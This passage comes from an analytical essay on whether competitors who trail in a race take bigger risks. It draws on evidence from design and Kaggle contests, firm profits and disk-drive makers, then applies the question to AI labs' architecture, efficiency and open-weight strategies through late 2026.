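Gross's explanation is that a favourite gains little from a better design. In his model, a designer's chance of winning is her share of the total quality of all designs in the contest. Suppose her first design has a quality of 1. Tweaking it adds another design of quality 1, while an original design has a 40% chance of a quality of 3 and a 60% chance of a quality of one third, averaging 1.4.

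If the rivals' designs have a total quality of 0.5, the tweak gives her an 80% chance of winning and the original design 79%. If they total 1.33, either choice gives her a 60% chance. If they total 4, the tweak gives her 33% and the original 35%. If they total 100, even an original design adds only about 1.3 percentage points to her chance of winning, worth about $3 of a $250 prize, so she will probably stop submitting designs.

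The original design in this example is better on average, and real original designs seem to be as well. Gross had five professional designers score all 316 five-star logos from 1 to 10, and left out one judge who gave very low scores. The original designs scored 0.67 points higher than the tweaks on average. The judges also disagreed more about the original designs, with a standard deviation of 1.59 points compared with 1.34 for the tweaks.

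The logo contests are therefore good evidence that competition draws people into uncertain work, but weaker evidence that people accept a worse average result when they are behind. Most of the effect comes from designers who are about level with a strong rival. Designers with low ratings are the clearest laggards, but they have a simpler reason to start afresh, since the sponsor didn't like their first design.

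### Contests with a public scoreboard

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The average prize was about $30,000, and nearly 900 teams entered each contest. A public leaderboard showed every score as it came in.

Teams were more likely to quit when they fell behind. A team whose score was one standard deviation further from the best score was 2.8 percentage points more likely to stop after that submission. Distance from the best score had almost no effect on quitting among teams that finished in the top quarter, though they may have finished there partly because they kept going. When somebody raised the top score sharply, total submissions fell by about 2%, but submissions from teams that finished in the top ten rose by about 5%.

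These results concern effort and quitting. In Lemus and Marshall's model, each team draws its scores from a range that depends on its ability and chooses only whether to make another attempt. They estimate that a leaderboard encourages more submissions in contests where the strongest teams' scores vary more, because the lead changes hands more often. The laggards in Liu's work also stay in a race longer when their research results vary more.

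Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, found a similar split in 755 software contests with random assignment. Adding rivals lowered most contestants' performance but raised that of the most skilled. These results are about performance, and a better score could come from harder work or a bolder approach.

Forecasting contests show the choice of risk more directly. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning a match, and a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). A forecaster who says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. One who says 100% has a higher average penalty, 0.30, but beats the first forecaster whenever the team wins, which is 70% of the time.

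*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites research showing that forecasters who want to rank highly typically report probabilities more extreme than they believe. It also describes how Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict a college basketball tournament. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and submitted the forecast with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Nobody was ahead or behind when he chose it, so the prizes and the size of the field gave him his reason to gamble.

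In programming contests where everyone can copy the leading entry, contestants can make a small change to it (a tweak) or try a very different solution (a leap). *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among those that took the lead. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. When leaps did take the lead, they improved the best score by eleven times as much on average as tweaks did, and their gains varied about eight times as widely.

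On these figures, the average leap improved the best score by somewhat more than the average tweak, counting the many entries that failed to improve it. But a leap takes longer to write, and a contestant whose leap fails has lost that time. The ratios don't separate contestants who were ahead from those who were behind. There is little reason to separate them, because a contestant can almost catch up by copying the leader, whereas companies can seldom close a gap so easily.

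*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* uses 45,793 entries from 19 programming contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012. It measures an entry's novelty by how much it differs from the current best one. This measure is closer to Cabral's choice between paths than Gross's, which compares designers' work mainly with their own earlier designs. A contestant whose entry differs from the leader's has chosen a different path, whereas a logo designer who abandons her own idea might be moving towards a rival's.

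### Disk drives and mainframes

Computer equipment makers have raced through many generations of products, and their launches are easy to date. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and firms entering or leaving the industry. The pattern agreed with the economist Jennifer Reinganum's work.

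Khanna (1995), in *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*, studied makers of large computers. According to *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023), Khanna, Lerner, and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004) all found that firms that are behind try to catch up. This conflicts with the idea that laggards become discouraged, but it doesn't show that they gamble.

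The theory is about the spread of results, but these four studies measured rates of innovation or research spending. Lerner measured whether a firm innovates, and *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) describes Khanna's measure as the introduction of new products. Khanna and Iansiti's *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D* (1997) examined how mainframe makers divided their research resources between stages of a project. Czarnitzki and Kraft compared how much challengers and incumbents invest in research.

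Innovation rates can even mislead researchers about which firms gamble. Suppose one company runs ten safe projects, each with a 90% chance of success, while another runs ten risky ones, each with a 5% chance. The first will launch about nine products. The second has a 60% chance of launching none, so a researcher who counts launches will usually conclude that it did hardly any research. If laggards took such gambles, they would appear to innovate less than leaders. Lerner's trailing firms innovated more, which could mean that they worked harder or that they took many small steps.

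They may also have had fewer existing profits to lose. Igami (2013), using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998, estimated that this replacement effect explains at least 51% of the delay between new entrants' innovations and those of established firms. Established firms were slower even though innovating cost them much less than it cost entrants.

### Weaker firms and unsteady profits

Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser (2004), in *The Ecology of Risk Taking*, directly measured the spread of companies' results, using accounts from 1975 to 1998 for 2,462 American companies outside finance and services. For each company, they fitted a straight line to its profits over time, measured how far the yearly figures strayed from the line, and divided that by the average profit. They measured quality by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. A high q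 means investors think the company is worth much more than its assets cost.

Companies with a higher q had steadier profits. In one group of manufacturers, the rank correlation between q and profit variability was between −0.34 and −0.41, depending on the definition of profit. It was about −0.24 to −0.32 in wholesale and retail trade, and close to zero among transport firms and utilities. The overall pattern remained strong after Degeorge and colleagues controlled for industry and size.

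Their explanation is based on reputation and doesn't involve a race. Investors can't see whether a company is good or bad, or how much risk it takes, so they judge it by its profits. Suppose half of all companies are good, and playing safe earns a good company 3 for certain and a bad one 2. A risky strategy gives the bad company a 19% chance of earning 3 and being mistaken for a good one. It lowers the bad company's average profit from 2 to 1.98, but raises its expected total value, including the price at which its owners can sell it, from 42 to 45.24.

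A good company, by contrast, does better by playing safe, which is worth 60.14 to it, while gambling is worth 57.59. Gambling would raise its average profit from 3 to 3.02 but create a 19% chance of earning 2 and looking bad. If only one company in ten is good, however, investors expect most companies to be bad, and good ones gamble too in the hope of standing out. A weak company can thus have a reason to gamble even without a prize to win or a rival to overtake.

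The variability of a company's profits is also an uncertain guide to the risk it chose. If two companies' profits stray equally far from their trend but one earns five times as much on average, the less profitable one scores five times as high on variability. Investors value profitable companies more, so some of the correlation may come from this arithmetic. Degeorge and colleagues also left out companies that lost money on average, so the data offer little evidence about the firms with the least to lose. Profits can also swing for reasons unrelated to a company's research, such as fuel prices or a recession.

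### Falling short of a target

Edward Bowman, a management scholar, had described a similar pattern in 1980. In most of the industries he examined, companies with higher average profits also had steadier profits. He called this a paradox because investors normally expect a higher average return in exchange for more risk. One of his explanations was that troubled companies take more risks.

In the behavioural account of this pattern, managers judge success against an aspiration level, a target they consider satisfactory, such as last year's profit or the industry average. James March and Zur Shapira argued in the 1980s that managers take more risks when they are below their target and become careful once they have reached it, because they don't want to slip back. Their 1992 model added survival as a second reference point. Managers who are thinking about the target take more risk the further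 the company falls below it, but those who are thinking about bankruptcy take less risk the closer the company gets to it.

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed instead that organisations under threat consider less information, concentrate control at the top and fall back on familiar routines, a pattern known as threat rigidity. A company losing a race would then repeat what worked before, even if a long shot were its only chance. The fund managers who took less risk when their jobs were in danger fit this theory, although their caution may also have been a sensible way to avoid dismissal.

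A firm that calculates strategically considers what it could win, while a firm that reacts to an aspiration level considers whether its present result is good enough. Falling behind a rival often brings lower profits, so a study that compares only leaders and laggards can't tell the two apart. The accounts make different predictions when a firm's position in the race and its performance against its target point in opposite directions:

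| Situation | Strategic calculation | Aspiration level | Threat rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well ahead of its only rival, but short of its own profit target | Plays safe | Gambles | Plays safe if managers see the shortfall as a threat |
| Behind in a winner-take-all race, but above its own profit target | Gambles | Plays safe | No clear change |
| Behind where reward is proportional to progress, and short of its target | Takes the project with the better average | Gambles | Falls back on familiar projects |
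| Ahead, with its survival suddenly in doubt for reasons outside the race | Depends on what failure would cost | Gambles or plays safe, depending on whether managers think about the target or survival | Falls back on familiar projects |

A change in the prize would be especially useful for finding out why a laggard gambles. If a new rule made second place worth much more, while profits and the gap stayed the same, a strategic laggard would become more cautious, but one gambling only to reach its usual profit would carry on as before. Lee's students gambled both when it could help them win and when it no longer could, which suggests that both motives can operate at once.

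Threat rigidity is harder to separate from a lack of money. A company that has lost sales may drop its experimental projects because it can't pay for them. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to study firms that had lost ground to a rival but still had plenty of cash. If those firms also retreated to familiar work, a lack of money would not explain it.

### What a measure of research risk needs

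Patents are the most common record of companies' research, though a project that produced nothing usually leaves no patent. Researchers can still estimate how widely the value of a firm's patents varies, for example by counting how often later patents cite each one. But a firm that files ten worthless patents and one excellent one may have gambled, or it may have filed for everything it found.

The risk of a research programme also depends on how many projects it includes. If each project's result has a standard deviation of 10 points and the results are independent, the average result of 25 projects has a standard deviation of only 2. If a company puts all its money into one of these projects, the standard deviation stays at 10, so its programme is much riskier even though the project itself is no riskier than the others. Small firms can often afford only a few projects, so their programmes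 will tend to be riskier whether they are ahead or behind.

Drug development offers better records, because American law requires companies to register most clinical trials after the earliest stage, including those that later fail. A researcher could take every drug that companies started testing, note how far each company was behind the best existing treatment at the time, and compare leaders and laggards on how often their drugs failed and how valuable the successful ones were. If laggards were gambling, they would have more failures and more exceptional successes than leaders, and their drugs would be worth less on average, counting the failures. Companies in most other industries, including AI, have no comparable duty to disclose the projects they abandon.

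## Efficiency and architecture bets by trailing AI labs

Outsiders can test AI labs' models, often on the day of release, so the gap between leading and trailing labs is easier to measure than in most industries, although different measurements give different answers.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of difficult tests that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the model's score as 65. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 47, and the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two.

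The order among the American labs changes quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, followed by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, the Chinese lab Z.ai and then Google. Two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led until Fable 5.2 passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

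The American labs are mostly close rivals that take turns in front, and the theory predicts little difference in risk-taking between such rivals. A lab that ranks seventh in September and first in November is hardly trailing. Chinese labs fit that description better. According to Epoch AI, American labs built every model at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date, from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

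Estimates of the gap diverged in 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had picked in advance and put the model about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked only about two months behind. DeepSeek's technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The estimate depends on which tests are used. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, at 97% against 100% on one exam, but scored 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, so labs can't tune their models to it.

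CAISI's data also show the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda and notes that the gap on the Intelligence Index had stayed roughly constant. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking skills was shrinking. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

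Percentages make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench benchmark, put it at 6% in June. By September it was 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, with a new DeepSeek model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's best scoring 83.4. On the Intelligence Index in November, the best Chinese score was 28% below the top one. There is little room for a gap when both models score above 80% on a test, and the gap is wider on harder questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of web-page coding in July, but The Decoder reports that it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models came close to 90%.

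Scores from different versions of an index can't be compared. On September 1, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66. After replacing some tests with harder ones, it gave the same model 53.

The number of months behind is the steadier measure, and most estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, so six months is about 7 points. A single new method has produced a jump of that size before. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 136.6 at release, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier, scored 130.0. Ordinary progress at the leaders' pace would not close the present gap, but one good idea might, so the theory predicts that a lagging lab will gamble.

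### Four tests for a gamble

An unusual project at a trailing lab counts as a laggard's gamble only if it meets four conditions:

- **Behind.** The lab trailed when it chose the project. Where it stood when the results came out doesn't matter.
- **Safer option.** The lab could have done something more predictable and chose not to.
- **Wider spread.** The project could have turned out much better or much worse than the safer option.
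- **Different path.** The leaders weren't already working the same way, so the lab didn't simply share their luck.

In theory, a true gamble also yields less progress on average, but nobody outside a lab knows how much progress it expected, so outsiders have to look instead at whether it had a safer option. A lab with nothing else to try gave up no average progress by trying something unusual.

### Distillation and other safe options

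The cheapest safe option is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes far less trial and error because the new model learns from answers that are already good. The result is fairly predictable but seldom better than the stronger model, so a trailing lab can use distillation to narrow the gap but is unlikely to overtake the leader with it.

Suppose a lab is six months behind the leader. Distillation would certainly cut the gap to three months. A new architecture has a one-in-ten chance of putting the lab three months ahead and otherwise leaves it ten months behind, so on average the lab would end up 8.7 months behind. If only the leader earns money, distillation is worthless and the lab should try the new architecture. If customers will pay for a cheaper model that is three months behind, the lab should distil.

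Customers do seem to want such models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of systems. But Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry may lose money until 2030 because of a price war among more than 1,100 models, Mint reports. Second place is worth something to these labs, but nobody knows how much, so the theory gives no firm prediction about whether they should gamble.

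Some evidence suggests that they took the safe option. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and said that tests of Kimi K3 fit the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. American labs block most requests for help with such attacks in their public models, so a lab copying those models would learn little about attacks from them.

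That evidence is circumstantial. K3 might be weak at hacking because Moonshot didn't train it for that, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny distilling. Distillation also doesn't rule out a gamble, since a lab can train a model with a new design on a rival's answers.

A company can also base its model on someone else's, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did with a Chinese open-weight model. Every lab discussed below could have done the same or used the standard design that most published models share.

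### DeepSeek's cheaper attention

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, has put much of its research into making models cheaper to run. Attention accounts for much of the computation. In this step, a model compares each token (a word or part of one) with every earlier token to work out which ones matter. In each layer of the model, a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens.

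In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, with a method called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. For each token, a lightweight scoring step runs over all the earlier tokens and picks 2,048 of them, and the model then does the full comparison with only those. For 100,000 tokens, that cuts the number of full comparisons from 5 billion to about 205 million.

DeepSeek also saves computation by using only a small part of its model for each token. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), most of which belong to separate "experts". Each token passes through only a few experts, so it uses about 37 billion parameters. V4 Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. It also compresses groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries before attention. DeepSeek reported that, on a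 text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory for earlier ones.

These designs are unusual in their details, but the range of possible results was probably narrow. DeepSeek had published an earlier form of sparse attention in February 2025, and then put the new one into a copy of an existing model to compare the two models directly. If the method had failed, the lab would have lost some months of a small team's work. Google's researchers had published the idea of using separate experts years before.

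DeepSeek's cost-saving designs have so far given it a price advantage but not the lead. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI's measure still put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier.

### Chips that a lab can't buy

American export rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, which offers a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency. A lab that can't get more chips has to get more out of the ones it has. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a similar view from Bloomberg Intelligence, that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach and may give up some performance.

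Giving up a little performance for a much cheaper sparse model is a predictable trade. It looks like accepting a lower average, but a gamble also requires a wider spread of possible results.

DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips is riskier. The company has been porting its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's CANN. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT moves data between chip and memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 20 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model.

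So the spread of possible outcomes was wide, and no American lab was on the same path. But the safer option was disappearing. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and in November 2026 the US tightened its rules on such rentals. A company in that position is preparing to lose its supplier, and it would have the same reason to do so if it were ahead.

### Moonshot's new optimizer and its big model

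Moonshot's most interesting bet was on the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Nearly everyone had used variants of an optimizer called Adam for a decade. In February 2025 Moonshot reported that a newer optimizer, Muon, reached the same quality with about half the computation, and in July it released Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon.

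A new optimizer can make a run unstable after weeks of training, with errors suddenly spiking. On a trillion-parameter model, that could waste most of the budget. Moonshot therefore tried Muon on a 16-billion-parameter model first, then added a step that stops the values inside attention from growing too large. It reported that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without such a spike. The lab took a real risk, but reduced it before paying for the full run. Epoch AI estimates that K2 Thinking, a later version, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4.

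Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a different sort of project, which Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes as a lab scaling up areas everyone knows about, such as data, algorithms and training environments. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). K3 came third on the Intelligence Index on release. It cost an average of $0.94 a task, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis.

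K3 brought Moonshot closer to the front than any of its earlier models had, using the same approach as the leaders. By late November, K3's successor was 18 points behind Fable 5.2. Following the leaders' approach with fewer chips than they had was a sensible plan if Moonshot wanted to sell a cheap, strong model, but it was never likely to be enough for first place.

### MiniMax tries linear attention and goes back

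MiniMax made the clearest gamble of the Chinese labs by replacing most of its model's attention with a method that doesn't compare tokens with each other at all.

In ordinary attention, the model gives each token t a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for a token is a weighted average of the earlier values, and each weight depends on how well the current query matches an earlier key. The function that computes the weights, called softmax, needs every query–key pair separately, which is where the n² comes from. Linear attention replaces softmax with a simple product, φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some fixed function. The output for token t is then

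φ(q_t) · [ φ(k_1)v_1 + φ(k_2)v_2 + … + φ(k_t)v_t ]

Because the query is now outside the bracket, the model can keep the bracket as a running total of fixed size, adding one term for each new token without going back to the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it. But everything the model has read has to fit into that one total, so details get mixed together.

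MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of MiniMax-01, a 456-billion-parameter model it released in January 2025, and ordinary attention in the eighth. The company said the model could handle texts of four million tokens. In June it added reasoning in a version called M1, and reported that this phase of training cost about $535,000 in chip rental.

In October 2025 MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer, reversing its earlier use of linear attention. One of the company's researchers explained that the older model had done as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests of the time. At larger scale, though, it was worse at problems that need several linked steps of reasoning, which those tests hardly covered. The software for linear attention was also less mature, which reduced the savings.

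This bet meets all four conditions. MiniMax was well behind, it could have used the standard design, the result was hard to foresee even after training, and no leading lab had announced a large model of this kind. MiniMax later went back to the standard design, as a trailing firm should when an unusual approach proves much worse.

Within days of M2's release, Moonshot published Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and reported that it outperformed full attention at the same size. Two competent labs had reached opposite conclusions about closely related designs, which suggests that the range of possible results was wide.

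### Writing a whole answer at once

Other groups have questioned whether models should generate text one token at a time. A standard language model does, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the model. A diffusion language model starts from a blanked-out answer and fills in many positions on each pass, correcting some as it goes, so it might finish the same answer in a few dozen passes.

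Inception Labs, a start-up founded by university researchers, released a diffusion model called Mercury in February 2025 and reported more than 1,000 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Three months later, Google showed Gemini Diffusion, which generated about 1,500 tokens a second. Its quality was that of a small model, and Google compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the smallest Gemini model of that generation.

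Inception has bet the whole company on diffusion, so the range of possible outcomes for that bet is also the range for the company. Google spent only a small fraction of its research budget on diffusion, and its main line of work stayed safe. An unusual project at a large lab is therefore weak evidence of the lab's willingness to take risks unless one also knows the project's share of the budget.

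Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, went further with its main product line. In November 2026 it released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times instead of once through many different ones. Artificial Analysis scored it at 20, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which had been out for several months.

### Start-ups that left the race

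Three companies, none of which appears in the rankings, have bet that language models are the wrong route, or at least an incomplete one.

AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, is trying to build world models, systems that predict what will happen next in their surroundings. It follows the ideas of its founder Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist. His method trains a model to predict a compressed description of the missing part of a scene, leaving out details it can't predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. A robot can then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that brings it closest to its goal. LeCun's group at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of video. After training on only 62 hours of robot data, the model could direct an arm to pick up unfamiliar objects.

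David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, also raised about $1 billion in 2026. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and he wants systems that learn by trial and error from their own experience instead of from human text. AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, but chess has exact rules and clear results, and it is uncertain how the method would work without them.

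Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product, and it keeps its methods secret. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that labs could no longer rely on scaling and that progress would again depend on new ideas.

These bets have a very wide range of possible outcomes and differ completely from the leaders' path, but it is much less clear that being behind caused them. LeCun set out his approach in 2022, when he worked for one of the richest labs in the world, and Silver argued for learning from experience while still at DeepMind. Both held these views before they were behind, and then left to act on them.

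The safer option is also doubtful, because a billion dollars isn't enough to compete with the leading language models, whose makers spend many times that. The start-ups resemble the followers in Andrews's model, who can no longer afford to catch up by the usual method. The start-ups' investors also hold shares in many companies, so they want each one to aim for an enormous success and can accept that most will fail.

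### xAI and sheer scale

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4. It tried to catch up by building bigger. In 2024 it assembled 100,000 Nvidia chips in a Memphis data centre in 122 days, and then doubled the number. Epoch AI estimates the training computation of several models of the time and scores them on its own index:

| Model | Release | Estimated training computation (operations) | Score |
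|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much computation as DeepSeek V3 and scored 2 points higher. Grok 4 used over seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch marks the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the scores could be off by a few points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the advantage of reasoning before it answered, unlike this version of Grok 3. Even so, xAI used a great deal of computation to get near the front.

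xAI's bet on scale was expensive but not a gamble in the theory's sense. Researchers have known since about 2020 that a language model's errors fall smoothly as computation grows, so a bigger training run is one of the more predictable projects in AI. Scaling was also how OpenAI had taken the lead. xAI raised its average progress by spending more, and by September 2026 Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind the leader.

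Meta recovered in a similar way. It fell behind in 2025, reorganised its AI work and spent heavily, then released Muse Wonder a little over a year later. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, rates that model behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

Among trailing labs, xAI and Meta had plenty of chips and chose scale, while Chinese labs were short of chips and chose efficiency. If being behind drove labs towards clever, efficient designs, xAI and Meta should have made more of them. Four or five companies don't prove much, but a chip shortage fits the pattern better than being behind does.

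| Bet | Behind? | Safer option? | Wider spread? | Different path? | A laggard's gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: sparse attention | Yes | Yes | Slightly; tested in stages | Partly | Mostly not |
| DeepSeek: Huawei chips | Yes | Disappearing | Yes | Yes | No; rules forced it |
| Moonshot: Muon and K2 | Yes | Yes | Somewhat; tested small first | Partly | A mild one |
| Moonshot: K3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
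| MiniMax: linear attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; it failed |
| Inception: diffusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; Google tried it too | Yes; result open |
| Thinking Machines: looped transformer | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, as far as is known | Probably; no lead so far |
| AMI, Ineffable, Safe Superintelligence | Started outside the race | Hardly affordable | Yes | Yes | Unclear; founders' beliefs explain it as well |
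| xAI: scale | Yes | Yes | No | No | No; heavy spending |

### A leader that gambled

The biggest recent change of method came from a leading lab, OpenAI, which released its first reasoning models in September 2024. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and their training rewards chains that end in a correct result. Since their release, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

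OpenAI was clearly ahead when it began the research that led to these models. It published work on rewarding correct steps of reasoning in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 gave it the longest lead that Epoch has recorded. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level by the time the first of these models came out, but the loss of that lead doesn't explain why OpenAI started the work.

The theory can explain why OpenAI took a risk on reasoning work while it was ahead. A leader should take a risky project that is good enough on average, and the reasoning work was at first a small part of OpenAI's research, so failure would have done little damage. These explanations are reasonable, but they also show how easily the theory can be made to fit a case that seems to contradict it.

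The other labs' response to OpenAI's reasoning model is stronger evidence against the idea that trailing labs gamble on different approaches. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's, and Moonshot published one in the same week. Google, Anthropic and xAI had theirs by the end of February. R1 is the most famous success of any trailing lab, and Interconnects credits it to a very quick pivot to reasoning. OpenAI published few details, so DeepSeek had to work out its own training method, but it was pursuing the same goal. Once reasoning was plainly much better than the alternatives, trailing labs adopted it, as Cabral's model predicts when some paths are much better than others.

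### What outsiders can't see

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish their designs and the leading American labs mostly don't, so anyone listing unusual architectures will find them at Chinese labs. OpenAI has never confirmed the design of GPT-4, but press reports described it as a mixture-of-experts model, the type of design that later made DeepSeek known for efficiency. The leaders may also use their own forms of sparse attention or new optimizers. If so, some of the bets marked "partly" in the table were never departures from the leaders' approach.

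Failures are harder still to count. MiniMax's is known because the company released the model and then explained why it gave up the method. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips became public through unnamed sources. Labs normally don't disclose architectures they tried and dropped, so the table above mostly lists bets that reached release.

Test scores offer a way around this, because a lab that takes more chances should improve less evenly. The figures in Epoch AI's table for 2025 fit that pattern. Over four successive OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 3.2, 0.2 and 1.8 points. Over four DeepSeek models, from R1 to V3.2, it rose by 2.4, fell by 3.2 and rose by 6.1. But that is only three changes per lab, and the margin of error for DeepSeek's third model alone is almost 8 points wide, so the swings could easily be noise in the tests. A fair comparison would need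 several years of releases from a dozen labs, all scored on the same version of the same index.

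## Open weights as a trailing lab's move

The Chinese labs that trail the frontier mostly release their models' weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta did the same when its models lagged behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. This contrast suggests that labs release weights when they are behind and stop when they are ahead. Releasing weights may be another gamble by trailing labs, depending on what a lab gives up by doing it and how predictable the return is.

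### What a lab gives up and what it gets

A lab that keeps its weights private can charge for every use. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists usage fees, subscriptions and payments for customised versions, and concludes that, other things equal, closing a model earns more in the short run than opening it. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model and compete on price. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) names seven platforms that sell access to Meta's latest open model, including Groq and Together AI.

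The lost revenue appears to be large. According to Tech Policy Press, open models do about a third of the work but bring in only 4% of the revenue. If both figures describe the same market, an open model brings in about a twelfth as much as a closed one for the same amount of work.

The lab also loses secrecy, because rivals can study the model, adapt it or build on it. It can't undo the release either. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's objection that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release. Amodei's worry is misuse, but the commercial effect is similar, because a lab that decides to keep its next model closed still can't withdraw the last one.
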